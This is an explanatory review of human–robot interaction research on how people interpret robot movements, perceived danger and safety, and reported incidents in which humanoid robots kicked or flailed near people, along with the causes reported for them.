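The size of the cap significantly affected legibility (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001). Every version with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct path, and the average score was highest at 40. Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that exaggerating the movement beyond some point would make it less legible, but they found no significant drop at caps above 40.

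The distribution of answers suggested why. With the highest caps, people tended to guess at the very beginning or wait until the end. So few stopped the video in the middle that the test couldn't detect whether that part of the movement was confusing.

They therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, who saw the first half of the direct path, the version with a cap of 40 or the version with a cap of 320. Participants named the target and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants were correct most often, and most confident, with the cap of 40. The paper reports the drop in confidence between 40 and 320 as significant but gives p = 0.45. This is presumably a misprint, since the accompanying statistic (t(57) = 2.43) corresponds to a p of about 0.02.

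The clearer result came from asking people how strongly they believed that the dot was going to neither target. They believed this much more strongly at 320 than at 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001), although the dot was going to one of them.

The experiment is good evidence that some exaggeration helps and that a lot of it confuses people, at least for a dot on a screen. Arms are more complicated. Dragan and Srinivasa also generated legible reaches for a robot arm with seven joints, but warned that nobody really knew which arm movements people expect. A path that is efficient for the motors may look odd to people, especially if the robot isn't built like them. Observers also differ in what they consider efficient. If the robot's model of what they consider efficient is wrong, it could exaggerate in the wrong direction.

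### How often people read the intended message

Participants in that experiment could see both targets. But a nod or a hesitant pause has no visible target, so observers have to come up with the possible meanings themselves.

In *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to act out eight messages with their own bodies and then pose a small robot arm to convey the same messages. The researchers sorted the 128 results into 13 expressions and showed videos of them to 260 other people, about 20 for each expression, who described in their own words what they thought the robot was expressing.

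Bector and colleagues instead had 55 participants watch animations of an arm approaching an object in four ways and, for each, choose from a list of confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, "none" and "other". In a more practical test, reported in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people clips of Spot, a robot dog made by Boston Dynamics, and asked them to choose its next action from six options. In some clips, the robot leaned or moved a limb to show where it was about to go. In others, it bowed, crouched or sat to show that it would let a pedestrian go first.

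| Study | Intended message | Form of answer | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leusmann and colleagues | Understanding or attention, shown by nodding | Own words | 88–100% |
| | Interest in an object, shown by inspecting it | Own words | 75–94% |
| | Rejection, shown by shaking the "head" | Own words | 73% |
| | Rejection, shown by turning away | Own words | 21% |
| | Fear, shown by backing away | Own words | 13–29% |
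| | Listening to a sound | Own words | 3–15% |
| Bector and colleagues | Confidence | List of six | 85% |
| | Fear | List of six | 69% |
| | Hesitance | List of six | 62% |
| | Curiosity | List of six | 53% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Next action, shown by body movement | List of six | 44% |

Leusmann and colleagues labeled people's descriptions, giving a few of them more than one label, and the percentages are shares of those labels. The ranges cover different versions of a movement and, for nodding, slightly different intended meanings.

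Participants recognized familiar gestures well, even on an arm with no head. They treated the end of the arm as a face, so they saw its up-and-down movement as nodding. Context seems to matter just as much. The videos of the robot inspecting an object included a Rubik's cube, but the videos of it listening included nothing to listen to. Bystanders in a real room would usually have more context, so the figure for listening may underestimate how well they would recognize it. Familiarity also depends on where people come from. Leusmann and colleagues point out that a nod expresses disagreement in Bulgaria.

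Part of the gap between the two results for fear probably comes from the list. Bector and colleagues showed all four movements together, so someone who had identified three could assign the last by elimination. But before seeing the list, participants had described each movement in their own words, and the most common word for the fearful one was "scared". That movement was also more dramatic, combining an abrupt retreat with a shiver, while the arm in the other study only leaned back, in one version after first leaning forward.

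People confused movements that had features in common. Thirteen of the 55 mistook the curious arm for a hesitant one, and both movements contained repeated pauses. Fourteen mistook the hesitant arm for a fearful one, and both contained pauses and retreats. In a second part of the study, Bector and colleagues changed one feature at a time. When the arm retreated more often, 54 people found it more hesitant and one found it less hesitant. More retreats also made the fearful arm look more fearful to 45 people and less fearful to three. People can therefore infer from a retreat that something is holding the robot back, but a retreat is poor evidence of whether that is doubt or fear.

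Speed had an equally clear effect on how confident the robot looked. Of 50 people asked which of two confident approaches was more confident, 49 chose the one with greater acceleration. A designer who wants an arm to look confident therefore has a reason to make it accelerate harder, which would also make it more dangerous to anyone in its way.

### Confidence without accuracy

When Spot gave no signal, people predicted its next action correctly about 14% of the time, roughly as often as if they had picked one of the six options at random. Yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. When Spot signaled with body movement, their accuracy rose to 44% and their confidence fell slightly, to 4.2. A bystander may therefore feel sure of what a robot is about to do while predicting no better than chance, and may feel less sure after getting a useful clue.

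Other signals worked better than body movement, with accuracy of about 58% for lights, 82% for a spoken message and 88% for text on the robot. The comparison is somewhat unfair to body movement, because the text could read "TURNING LEFT" when "Turn Left" was one of the answers, and Cohen and colleagues hadn't optimised the movements for legibility. Still, words seem safer for messages that people must not misunderstand, if people can see or hear the words and know the language.

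High ratings for a robot's movements don't show that people understood them. Hu and colleagues' participants rated the expressive lamp higher on qualities such as engagement and intelligence, by an average of 56 to 29 out of 100, but the researchers didn't check whether participants understood what the lamp's movements meant.

In *ExpressMM*, Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language-action model to control a small wheeled robot with an arm. Twenty-three engineering students watched it hold tools, follow a researcher and respond to requests. Their median rating for the statement "I could easily interpret the robot's intentions" was 4 out of 5. The students weren't asked what those intentions were, and the robot also spoke, so the score can't show how much they learned from its movement.

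Two other items in that questionnaire are hard to interpret. The students gave a median of 4 both to "I would not trust the robot to safely hold objects" and to the statement that the robot did not behave predictably. The paper takes the first score as a sign of distrust, but concludes from the second that the students found the robot predictable. If the second score is read like the first, most students found the robot unpredictable. This needn't contradict their view that its intentions were easy to interpret, since a movement can be legible without being predictable.

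### When a gesture changes its meaning on a robot

A robot that copies a person's movements won't necessarily convey the same message. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) studied this in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, using Geister, a board game in which each player has good and evil ghosts and hides which ones are good. A player wants the opponent to capture the evil ghosts and leave the good ones alone.

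The researchers asked eight men to move an evil ghost piece in a way that conveyed "I want you to capture this". Most of them paused longer before lifting it. When a robot arm paused for a long time at the same point, ten observers rated it as more intelligent, but not as significantly keener to have the piece captured.

Another cue, the speed of withdrawal, did carry over to the robot. Most of the eight men withdrew their hands faster after moving the evil ghost, and observers who saw a video of the robot withdrawing faster also thought that it was keener for the piece to be captured. In ordinary games, however, players tended to withdraw faster after moving a good ghost, so an observer who relied on the deliberate signal would tend to mistake good ghosts for evil ones and evil ghosts for good ones.

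These results are suggestive at best. The data from ordinary games came from four players and 29 moves. The researchers compared six altered movements with a baseline on seven measures, making 42 comparisons with the real robot and another 42 on video. They reported effects at p < 0.1, a threshold that about four of each 42 would pass by chance. Five passed with the real robot and three on video.

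### Harm was not among the answers

None of these studies offered "about to harm me" as an answer. Participants watching Spot could choose turning left or right, moving straight ahead, letting the pedestrian go, stopping, or "other". Participants in the uncertainty study could choose one of four states, "none", or "other". Tashiro, Hu, Pashangpour and their colleagues collected ratings rather than asking what the robot was about to do. Some of those ratings concerned safety and comfort, but a person can be uncomfortable near a robot without expecting it to hit them.

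Participants in Leusmann and colleagues' study could have written that the robot was about to attack. The researchers sorted the answers into groups such as curiosity, agreement and fearful reactions, but none of the groups described in the paper is for threats or attacks. The closest is negative emotion, which includes anger and sadness and accounts for 6 of the 333 labels. This is mildly reassuring about small robot arms that nod and look at cubes. However, participants had first read an introduction to the robot's nonverbal communication, which was unlikely to make them think of an attack.

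The instructions also pushed people towards finding a message. Leusmann and colleagues excluded 26 participants who only described the movement instead of interpreting it. That makes sense in a study of how well people understand gestures, but it removes some of the people who may have seen the movement as a by-product, so the study can't show how often observers find a message where there is none.

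Participants choosing from a list that doesn't include harm are like the visitor who never considers that the robot might strike. The arm that 85% of people recognised as confident moved directly towards its target, with one pause and no retreats. If it had been moving towards somebody's face, participants with the same list might well have chosen "confident" again, correctly describing its manner but missing the danger.

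The recognition rates therefore don't show how often people would notice a robot preparing to hit someone, or how often they would mistake a greeting for a blow. An experiment could measure both using the method of the 2013 study. Participants would watch animations of high-fives and slaps that begin alike, stop each one as soon as they felt sure, and choose between "greet", "hit" and "neither". The experimenters would need to report the share of slaps identified before contact separately from the share of high-fives mistaken for slaps, because a participant who answered "hit" every time would identify every slap.

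## Perceived danger and actual danger

The physical risk from a robot depends on how likely it is to injure someone and how badly. Perceived danger is the harm an observer expects, which can be more or less than the risk warrants. A visitor may flinch at a robot arm that swings behind thick glass. An arm that has paused halfway through its program looks harmless, but it could break the wrist of a technician who reaches past it just as it restarts.

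Neither arm is preparing to do harm, so risk, perceived danger and purpose need separate evidence.

Researchers have studied perceived safety more often than perceived danger. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 114 papers on perceived safety and argued that a robot has to be both safe and perceived as safe. But the definition it quotes covers both how dangerous a robot seems and how comfortable people are near it.

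### The Perceived Danger Scale

Molan, McCurry and colleagues offered a narrower measure in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (January 2025). They defined perceived danger as "the anticipation of harmful consequences" of a real or imagined interaction with another entity. They avoided defining it as a lack of safety because people seldom think about feeling safe until they start to feel unsafe.

The scale has 12 questions, each with six possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely". They fall into four components.

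| Component | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Affective states | How nervous, anxious and stressed they would feel |
| Physical vulnerability | How exposed to injury they would be, how severe the injury might be, and how likely the robot was to cause pain |
| Ominousness | How menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot was |
| Cognitive readiness | How alert, vigilant and cautious they would be |

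To find these components, Molan and colleagues had 340 people each watch one of four robot videos online and answer 22 candidate questions as if they were the person in the video. A factor analysis found four groups of questions whose answers tended to rise and fall together. The researchers kept the three questions most closely tied to each group, and these did not include "How dangerous was the robot?"

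They then showed four new videos to 159 other people. The answers best fitted what statisticians call a bifactor model, in which the answer to question i is

$$x_i = a_i G + b_i S + \varepsilon_i$$

G is the person's general sense of danger, S is the part specific to the question's component, a and b are weights, and ε is noise. A researcher can therefore average all 12 answers or look at one component separately.

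Separate scores could be useful for the robot that turns round with a knife in its hand. A cook next to it might feel exposed to injury and stay alert without finding the robot menacing. Ominousness is the component closest to a judgement about purpose. People didn't separate the components much, though. In the first study, ominousness and physical vulnerability correlated at 0.79, so people who thought they could get hurt usually found the robot menacing too.

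Molan and colleagues compared their scale with the most widely used older measure, the perceived-safety part of the 2009 Godspeed questionnaires. On the older scale, people rate their emotional state from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. The researchers showed 104 people three videos: a robot dog walking towards somebody, a robot touching a girl's cheeks, and a huge arm flipping a person in a chair upside down and throwing them out of it. Participants rated each video on both scales, then ranked the three from least to most dangerous. The new scale predicted the rankings better, scoring 511 against 607 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. It also did better when another 124 people ranked the videos by safety, scoring 600 against 732.

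The comparison somewhat favored the twelve-question scale. Twelve questions usually give a steadier score than three, and questions about injury and threat are closer to the ranking task than questions about calm. More importantly, the rankings were also opinions, so the comparison shows that the scale captures what people consider dangerous, but not whether they are right.

In all the online studies, people who already disliked the idea of close contact with robots gave higher danger ratings, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55.

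### A robot dog drops a screwdriver

Molan and colleagues ran an in-person test using Spot, a robot dog with an arm on its back. Each of 21 participants stood and watched Spot take a screwdriver from a pegboard, turn round, walk towards them and drop it about a metre in front of them. Spot did this once at 0.5 metres per second and once at 2 metres per second, and it also dropped the screwdriver faster in the faster run. Such a test is partly meant to frighten people a little, so the researchers took precautions against accidents. Spot started 4 metres away and could travel no more than 3. A timer would stop it if it walked for too long, and somebody had an emergency stop button ready. The participants knew all this beforehand.

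The average score for perceived danger was 2.09 out of 6 for the slow approach and 2.37 for the fast one (p = 0.02). Participants were right if they thought the fast Spot would hit harder, but with the precautions in place it was very unlikely to hit them at either speed.

Both scores were low, perhaps because people believed what they had heard about the precautions. The experiment can't confirm this, since nobody took part without them. It also can't show whether the screwdriver made Spot more alarming, because Spot carried it every time.

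### A safer path that people didn't notice

An early experiment at the University of British Columbia found a gap in the other direction. Kulić and Croft, in *Safe motion planning for human-robot interaction*, wrote a planner that chooses a robot arm's path partly by how much harm a collision would do. Its danger criterion has two ingredients:

- One is the arm's inertia. An arm that folds in close to its base has less inertia than one at full stretch, so it hits less hard.
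- The other is the distance between the arm's centre of mass and the person's. The planner uses the centre of mass rather than the nearest point so that the gripper can still hand something over while the bulk of the arm stays back.

They compared this planner with a conventional one that only avoided obstacles and headed for the goal. Thirty-six people sat facing a small laboratory arm while it performed two tasks with each planner at three speeds, making 12 movements in all. After each movement, they rated their anxiety, calm and surprise from 1 to 5. The two planners' paths had the same peak speed, and their average speeds differed by no more than 10%. *Physiological and subjective responses to articulated robot motion* (2007), a paper on the same 36 people, describes the trial as the first of its kind for human-scale movements, as far as its authors knew.

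People were less anxious with the safer paths at medium and high speed. At slow speed, their ratings didn't depend on which planner had chosen the path, even though one path kept more of the arm's mass away from them.

From the sums of squares that Kulić and Croft report, differences in speed account for about 42% of the variation in anxiety ratings, and the choice of path planner for about 1%. Slowing this arm down would therefore have done much more to make it feel safe than replanning its path.

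The participants' indifference at the slow speed may have been reasonable. The slow movements ran at a tenth of the fast speed, so they carried about a hundredth of the energy, and any difference between the two paths shrank accordingly. Indifference would be less reasonable near a heavy industrial arm, which can crush a hand even when moving slowly.

### Stretching out the arms

In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2027; released September 2026), 41 seated people clicked a computer mouse to stop an approaching humanoid robot when it reached the limit of the distance they found comfortable. The robot was 1.18 metres tall and weighed about 30 kilograms. It started 3.5 metres away and walked straight towards them at 0.4 metres per second. It held its arms still in one of four postures, with its hands either level with the front of its torso or 25, 35 or 45 centimetres ahead of it.

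With its arms down, the robot stopped an average of 62 to 66 centimetres away, depending on the room. With its arms fully extended, it stopped about 98 centimetres away, 31 to 36 centimetres further back. But Gao and colleagues measured these distances from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, and extending the arms moved the hands forward by 45 centimetres. On average, people therefore let the extended hands come 9 to 14 centimetres closer than the front of the torso had come when the arms were down.

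| Hands ahead of torso | Extra stopping distance, on average | How much closer the front of the robot came | 80% boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | – | – | 0.88 m |
| 25 cm | 6–10 cm | 15–19 cm | 1.18 m |
| 35 cm | 13–14 cm | 21–22 cm | 1.26 m |
| 45 cm | 31–36 cm | 9–14 cm | 1.47 m |

The ranges cover the two rooms, and the third column is the difference between the first two. The 80% boundary is the distance that would have satisfied four out of five people. If the robot stopped there by itself, only about one person in five would already have pressed the button.

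Full extension of the arms, however, moves the boundary out by 59 centimetres, which is more than the 45 centimetres the arms take up. More cautious people therefore seem to have kept the hands further away, while the average person let them come closer. Gao and colleagues can't tell whether participants judged by the torso, the nearest point or the whole posture.

The robot may have been more dangerous with its arms lowered, if danger depends on what it could reach within the next second or so. It stood 31 to 36 centimetres nearer than it did with its arms extended, and it could have raised its arms. However, the extended hands were 9 to 14 centimetres closer, which at this walking speed would mean contact about a quarter to a third of a second sooner if the button failed. People seem to have responded mainly to where the arms were, and less to where they could move.

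Designers could make a robot more acceptable by having it lower its arms. Gao and colleagues predict a 20% chance that a person would stop a robot with outstretched arms at 1.47 metres. If the robot halts there and lowers its arms, the predicted chance falls to 3.9%, and it rises only to 7.8% if the robot then continues to 1.10 metres. They calculated these figures from the stopping distances, and no participant watched a robot make these movements. Lowering the arms would not reduce the robot's ability to hit anyone, and Gao and colleagues rightly treat preventing collisions as a separate requirement that comes first.

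These distances shouldn't be applied to larger or faster machines. The participants came mainly from a university community, sat still and saw one small robot approach from the front. Its arms never moved relative to its body, whereas a robot that raises an arm to wave changes its reach while people watch. The recorded distances were also affected by how long people took to press the button and the robot took to stop. Participants were marking the limit of their comfort, which they may reach well before they expect to get hurt.

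### When the ratings change and the walking doesn't

Gao and colleagues studied people's responses to a robot in two rooms, 2.5 and 5 metres wide. Thirty-six of the 41 participants felt more constrained by the robot's closeness in the narrower room, but the researchers detected no difference between the rooms in where people stopped it.

Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spot*, found a similar split with two styles of robot dog. Their "dominant" Spot trotted on extended legs with its arm raised, while their "submissive" Spot crawled on bent legs with its arm tucked in. Both had a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and were set to leave the same amount of room around obstacles. Each of 21 people walked past the robot or across its path 32 times, in a taped-off corridor and at an intersection.

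Participants rated the submissive robot as safer than the dominant one (3.5 versus 3.2 out of 5, p < 0.001). Eleven of the 21 described the dominant robot in more negative terms, such as "intimidating", "scary" or "arrogant". But Hashimoto and colleagues found no significant difference between the two robots in how close people came to them, how soon people got past them or who crossed the intersection first.

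The raised posture may have bothered people without changing what they expected the robot to do. Or they may have wanted to give it more room but couldn't, because the corridor was only 1.2 metres wide. A study of 21 people could also miss a small difference. Still, the result is reason for caution about using questionnaire scores to predict how people will behave.

Some of the unease may have reflected a real danger. One participant worried that their arms would touch the taller robot as they swung them while walking. Another was intimidated because it was at eye level. In this case, people were partly reacting to a face that wasn't there, because they mistook the gripper on the end of Spot's arm for its eyes.

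The submissive posture didn't reassure everyone either. One participant thought the crouching robot looked like a stalking animal and might pounce. In both styles, the robot's task was to walk to the other end of the path.

### The moment of entry

Wearable robotic limbs come much closer to people than a robot dog does. In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 18 people with a pair of back-mounted robotic arms. The arms passed them cups and helped them sort snack packs. A hidden operator steered the arms, but the participants interacted with them as if they were autonomous. The arms had soft padding, limits on speed and reach, and two emergency stops.

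The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. They divided each interaction into four phases: approach and entry, handover, support, and withdrawal. Arousal was highest during approach and entry and didn't differ among the other three phases, although the arms also worked close to the body while they handed things over or held them steady. People seem to have reacted most to the arm's arrival.

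Participants also responded less strongly to an approach when the arms followed rules they had written themselves, such as staying away from the face or pausing before coming in. The median response, on a standardised scale, was 0.25 in that part of the session and 0.85 in the part where the arms followed a fixed script. The researchers detected no such difference in the other phases. Participants rated the arms as safer under their own rules, at 3.33 out of 5 compared with 3.00 under the script.

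The padding and limits were in place in both parts, so the fall in arousal is unlikely to reflect an equally large fall in physical risk. Participants who had written the rules knew more about what was coming, but they had also chosen gentler routes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing from the effect of the movement itself. Surprise would also raise arousal, so arousal isn't a measure of fear alone. Nobody pressed the stop button, and several participants later said some approaches had felt too close or "a bit scary" but that the arms had never seemed out of control.

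Their comments also suggest that faster movement isn't always more alarming. One participant said, "Creeping makes me nervous", and preferred an arm that did its job and moved away. Another disliked an arm that hovered, because they couldn't tell what it was waiting for. Many wanted a short pause before the arm came near the face, then a decisive movement. Slowing a robot to a crawl next to someone's head to make it gentler may worry them more.

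### The same approach, a different observer

Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, put differences between observers into a formula. For a robot that is approaching a person, their safety score is

$$\text{Safety} = \left[\frac{d - \left(\dfrac{v^2}{2A} + D_{\min}\right)}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right]^{\rho}$$

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, and A is the robot's maximum deceleration, so v²/2A is the distance the robot needs to stop. D_min is the closest the robot may come, for example 0.46 metres, and D_max is a distance that counts as fully safe, for example 3.7 metres. The score is limited to the range 0 to 1. The terms inside the brackets are all physical, while the exponent ρ describes the person and is higher for someone who is harder to reassure.

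Suppose a robot is 2 metres away and approaching at 0.5 metres per second, and that it can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.125 metres to stop, and the fraction is about 0.44. For the same robot, distance and speed, the safety score is 0.66 for a relaxed person with ρ = 0.5 and 0.19 for a wary one with ρ = 2.

Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ to the ratings of 61 people in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty-one played casualties whom a wheeled robot carried along an 11-metre route, and 30 stood by and watched. Repeated exposure made the casualties feel less safe, although the robot kept to the same route and the same three ways of driving. The researchers had expected people to feel safer as they got used to the robot.

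Hashimoto and colleagues were also surprised to find that participants who had met a Spot in person rated it slightly less safe than those who knew it only from photos or videos, at 3.3 against 3.5. Some explained that seeing it stumble or behave inconsistently had made them less confident. Experience with a robot doesn't always reassure people, and it may sometimes correct an impression that was too favorable.

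Feeling safe can also be a hazard. Molan and colleagues mention research showing that new drivers crash more often after skid-control training, possibly because it makes them feel safer and take more risks. By the same reasoning, people could be more likely to stand where a robot can hurt them if it looks meek. None of these robot experiments tested this possibility.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

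*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, Science Robotics, July 2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether a robot that gestures and nods seems friendlier and so gets more benefit of the doubt. Fifty men talked with Pepper, a commercial humanoid, while a hidden operator controlled it from a script. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, half of the men met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh", while the other half met one that said the same things but stayed motionless.

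Pepper argued with each man about which item would be most useful on a desert island and how to rank five paintings. Its first two conversations went smoothly. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad reasoning. The researchers measured activity in the front of the men's brains, the hormone oxytocin in their saliva, their reported trust, and how often they changed their minds to match Pepper's advice.

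Trust fell sharply once Pepper started making mistakes, whether it was animated or motionless, and the robot's influence on decisions dropped by more than half. Expressiveness most clearly changed the response in the brain. When the animated Pepper made mistakes, activity rose in two regions that people use to track broken expectations and to work out what others intend. Men with higher oxytocin during those mistakes also trusted the robot less. The researchers did not find this pattern with the motionless Pepper.

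Accounts of the study differ on whether people lost more trust in the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* says that trust in it fell faster and more dramatically. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, who ran the study, wrote that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that the difference was in how people's brains handled the moment. Drexel says that reported trust fell for both robots, but that the loss affected people's decisions only with the expressive one. The researchers' own summary is the safest guide, and it doesn't support the claim that expressive robots always lose more trust.

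The study also measured trust in a conversation partner, which is quite different from perceived danger. Participants weren't asked whether they thought Pepper might hit them. Rubagotti and colleagues distinguish trust that a robot won't hurt you from trust that it will do its job, and Pepper's bad advice about desert islands mainly concerns the second.

The researchers think people treated the motionless robot's errors as glitches and the expressive robot's errors more like bad manners. It would be worth testing whether the same holds for physical mistakes. If it does, people might think a robot that had been waving and nodding knocked over a glass on purpose, but that a plain one was merely faulty. Expressive movement would then make accidents look more like attacks without making them any more harmful. The brain data alone can't establish the researchers' interpretation, because one of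 the two regions also responds to uncertainty, and an animated robot that suddenly talks nonsense is confusing. All the participants were young men, and they met only one kind of robot.

### Whether any of these features indicates purpose

Speed is the best-supported cause of perceived danger, with clear effects on ratings of both a robot arm and a robot dog. Reach, posture and entry into the space near the body each have support from one fairly small experiment. The effect of objects in the robot's hand is the least certain, because none of these studies compared a robot holding something with the same robot empty-handed. A knife presumably makes a robot more alarming, but one of Zhou and colleagues' participants was happier for an arm to come up towards them if it was carrying something and not pointing it at them, perhaps because the object explained why the arm was coming.

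Most of these features are reasonable to worry about because they affect how badly and how soon a robot could hurt someone. A faster arm hits harder, and a closer one leaves less time to get out of the way. But how strongly a feature suggests that the robot is preparing to do harm depends on the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often the same feature appears in harmless movement.

A robot has to enter a person's near space to punch them, so an arm that stays well out of range is good evidence that no punch is about to land. But a robot also has to come that close to hand over a cup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arm enters a person's near space before every blow and in 90% of harmless movements at a serving counter. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so seeing the arm come close should hardly change an observer's estimate of the danger. In a museum where robots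 normally keep their distance, and an arm comes that close in only 2% of harmless movements, the ratio would be 50.

The same is true of speed, as in the fast swings of dancing robots. None of these features indicates purpose by itself, and an observer who doesn't know what is normal for the robot can't tell how much weight to give them.

Posture is a particularly poor guide to actual danger because it is easy to change. Someone who wanted to use a robot to grab a person could have it approach with its arms down. About four out of five people in Gao and colleagues' study would have let a robot in that posture come within 88 centimetres.

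## Robots that seemed to attack, and why they moved as they did

A claim that a robot attacked someone usually implies that the movement looked like an attack, that it had a particular cause, and that it hurt somebody. Any of these can be true without the others. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), another catalogue entry with AI-generated labels, concerns a robot that kicked out at a man who had pushed it. The entry lists the harm as physical injury, although the store wrote that everyone was fine. It also describes the movement as an attack by the robot, but includes the possibility that a person was steering it.

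| Incident | How it looked | Reported cause | Reported injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a crane in China, May 2025 | Wild blows at two engineers | Balance control or a programming error, unconfirmed | None |
| Fighting company's robot on a crane, July 2025 | Wild thrashing until the crane fell | Program run with the feet off the ground | None |
| Museum in Xiangyang, November 2025 | Kick during a demonstration | Staff misjudged the safe distance | Girl hit in the mouth |
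| Shopping centre in Linyi, March 2026 | Kick during a show | Boy crossed the safety line and the routine ran on | Boy hurt, severity unclear |
| Amusement park in Xinjiang, June 2026 | Spinning kick during a show | Not established | Boy hit in the abdomen, not seriously hurt |
| Shop in Saratov, footage from September 2026 | Kicks at a man who had pushed the robot | Disputed | None |

The robots on cranes looked the most violent and injured nobody. The three children who got hurt were watching entertainment.

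### Two robots on cranes

The robot in the May 2025 video was apparently a Unitree H1, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall that weighs 47 kilograms. It was hanging from a frame, a common way to keep robots from falling during tests, when it suddenly began to flail. According to heise's *Malfunction*, the two engineers dodged its blows, and one of them managed to reposition the slipping frame and switch the robot off. The robot was strong enough to hurt them. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives its joint torque as 360 newton-metres, enough to hold up about 37 kilograms at the end of a one-metre bar.

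The most likely explanation, which New Atlas took from a YouTube channel, is that the robot was moving to keep its balance. The tether held it by the head, which may have interfered with its balance sensing, and it may have responded with drastic corrections.

A balance controller measures how far the robot is tilting and orders movements to reduce the tilt. In a much simplified version, the tilt after each correction is

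$$e_{n+1} = (1 - kb)\,e_n$$

Here e is the tilt, k is how strongly the controller reacts, and b is how much a given reaction changes the tilt. Engineers choose k for a robot that stands on the floor. If kb is 0.5 there (the numbers here are invented), a tilt of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. On a crane, the feet have nothing to push against and the tether pulls the body around, so b is different. If kb becomes 2.5, every correction overshoots, and the tilt goes from 10 degrees to 15 the other way, then back to 22.5, then to about 34 the other way. The controller is applying the same rule, but the robot swings harder each time, which an onlooker could easily take for rage.

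Unitree hadn't confirmed this explanation when New Atlas wrote about it. New Atlas also thought it possible that a program hadn't run as expected, and heise suspected an error in the code. The robot was in a factory according to heise, while New Atlas passes on a suggestion that it was at a public event. The explanations can overlap, since starting a program written for a standing robot while the robot is hanging would be a human mistake that causes a balance problem.

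The owner of another H1 said he had done this. In July 2025, Cix Liv of the robot combat company REK posted a clip of an H1 thrashing on its crane until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing the people nearby. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) quotes him as saying, "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". A policy here is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its joints.

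Liv was in a position to know which program his team had started, so his account is better evidence of a cause than anything outsiders inferred from the May video. But nobody had independently verified the clip, and he had asked people to make it go viral to help him pay for repairs. If he is right, the May explanation becomes more plausible, because both robots were the same model in the same position, but his account still doesn't show what the engineers in May were running.

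Such faults still occur. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists robots that thrashed, hit barriers or broke at the waist that August, during preparations for the World Humanoid Robot Games and the World Robot Conference. It attributes these failures to technical faults and reports property damage.

A person standing by either crane could have seen beforehand that the robot's feet were off the floor and that somebody was about to switch it on, but not which program would run. That was reason enough to stand out of reach of its arms and legs, but not to expect an attack. Once the flailing began, the person could have checked whether the blows followed people as they moved, because a robot that was only reacting to its tether would not aim at them.

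### Three children at martial-arts shows

The robot in Xinjiang was clearly performing to music. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* describes the footage, which NBC News shared in June 2026. Children and adults stand around the robot as it throws a few punches, turns in a circle and raises its leg, which hits a child.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1, a smaller model than the H1, and the show took place at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden. The robot performed close to children without clear barriers. It kicked the boy in the abdomen and he doubled over, but his mother said he was not seriously hurt. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) adds that his parents went to the police and some commentators called for buffer zones at such shows.

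The word "attack" in TVB's headline describes how the kick looked from the boy's side. The database lists the exact cause as not established. The simplest explanation is that the robot carried out its routine as planned while a child stood in the leg's path, but an operator could also have started the kick at a bad moment, or the robot could have drifted from its starting position. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, has a subheading in which engineers describe the robot as functioning "as intended", but the article quotes no engineers. Even if an engineer did say this, a robot can work as intended and still kick a child, because its programmers may have designed the routine for an empty floor.

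The other two children's cases come from *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), a September 2026 article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In November 2025, staff at the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, demonstrated a robot during a kindergarten group's visit. They misjudged the safe distance, and the robot kicked a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. More than nine months later, the museum confirmed to the reporter that it had reached a settlement with her parents.

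The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) gives a graver account of the same kick, in which the girl lost four teeth. The two accounts are compatible, since a blow to the upper lip can knock out teeth. Someone had started the kick while the girl was too close, and neither account suggests that anything was wrong with the robot.

The organisers had taken more care in Linyi, Shandong province, where 胡 recounts that four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping centre in March 2026. Staff had put up a safety line and repeatedly warned people to keep back, but curious children climbed over it to touch the robots. One robot was in the middle of a continuous martial-arts sequence when its leg struck a boy who had crossed the line.

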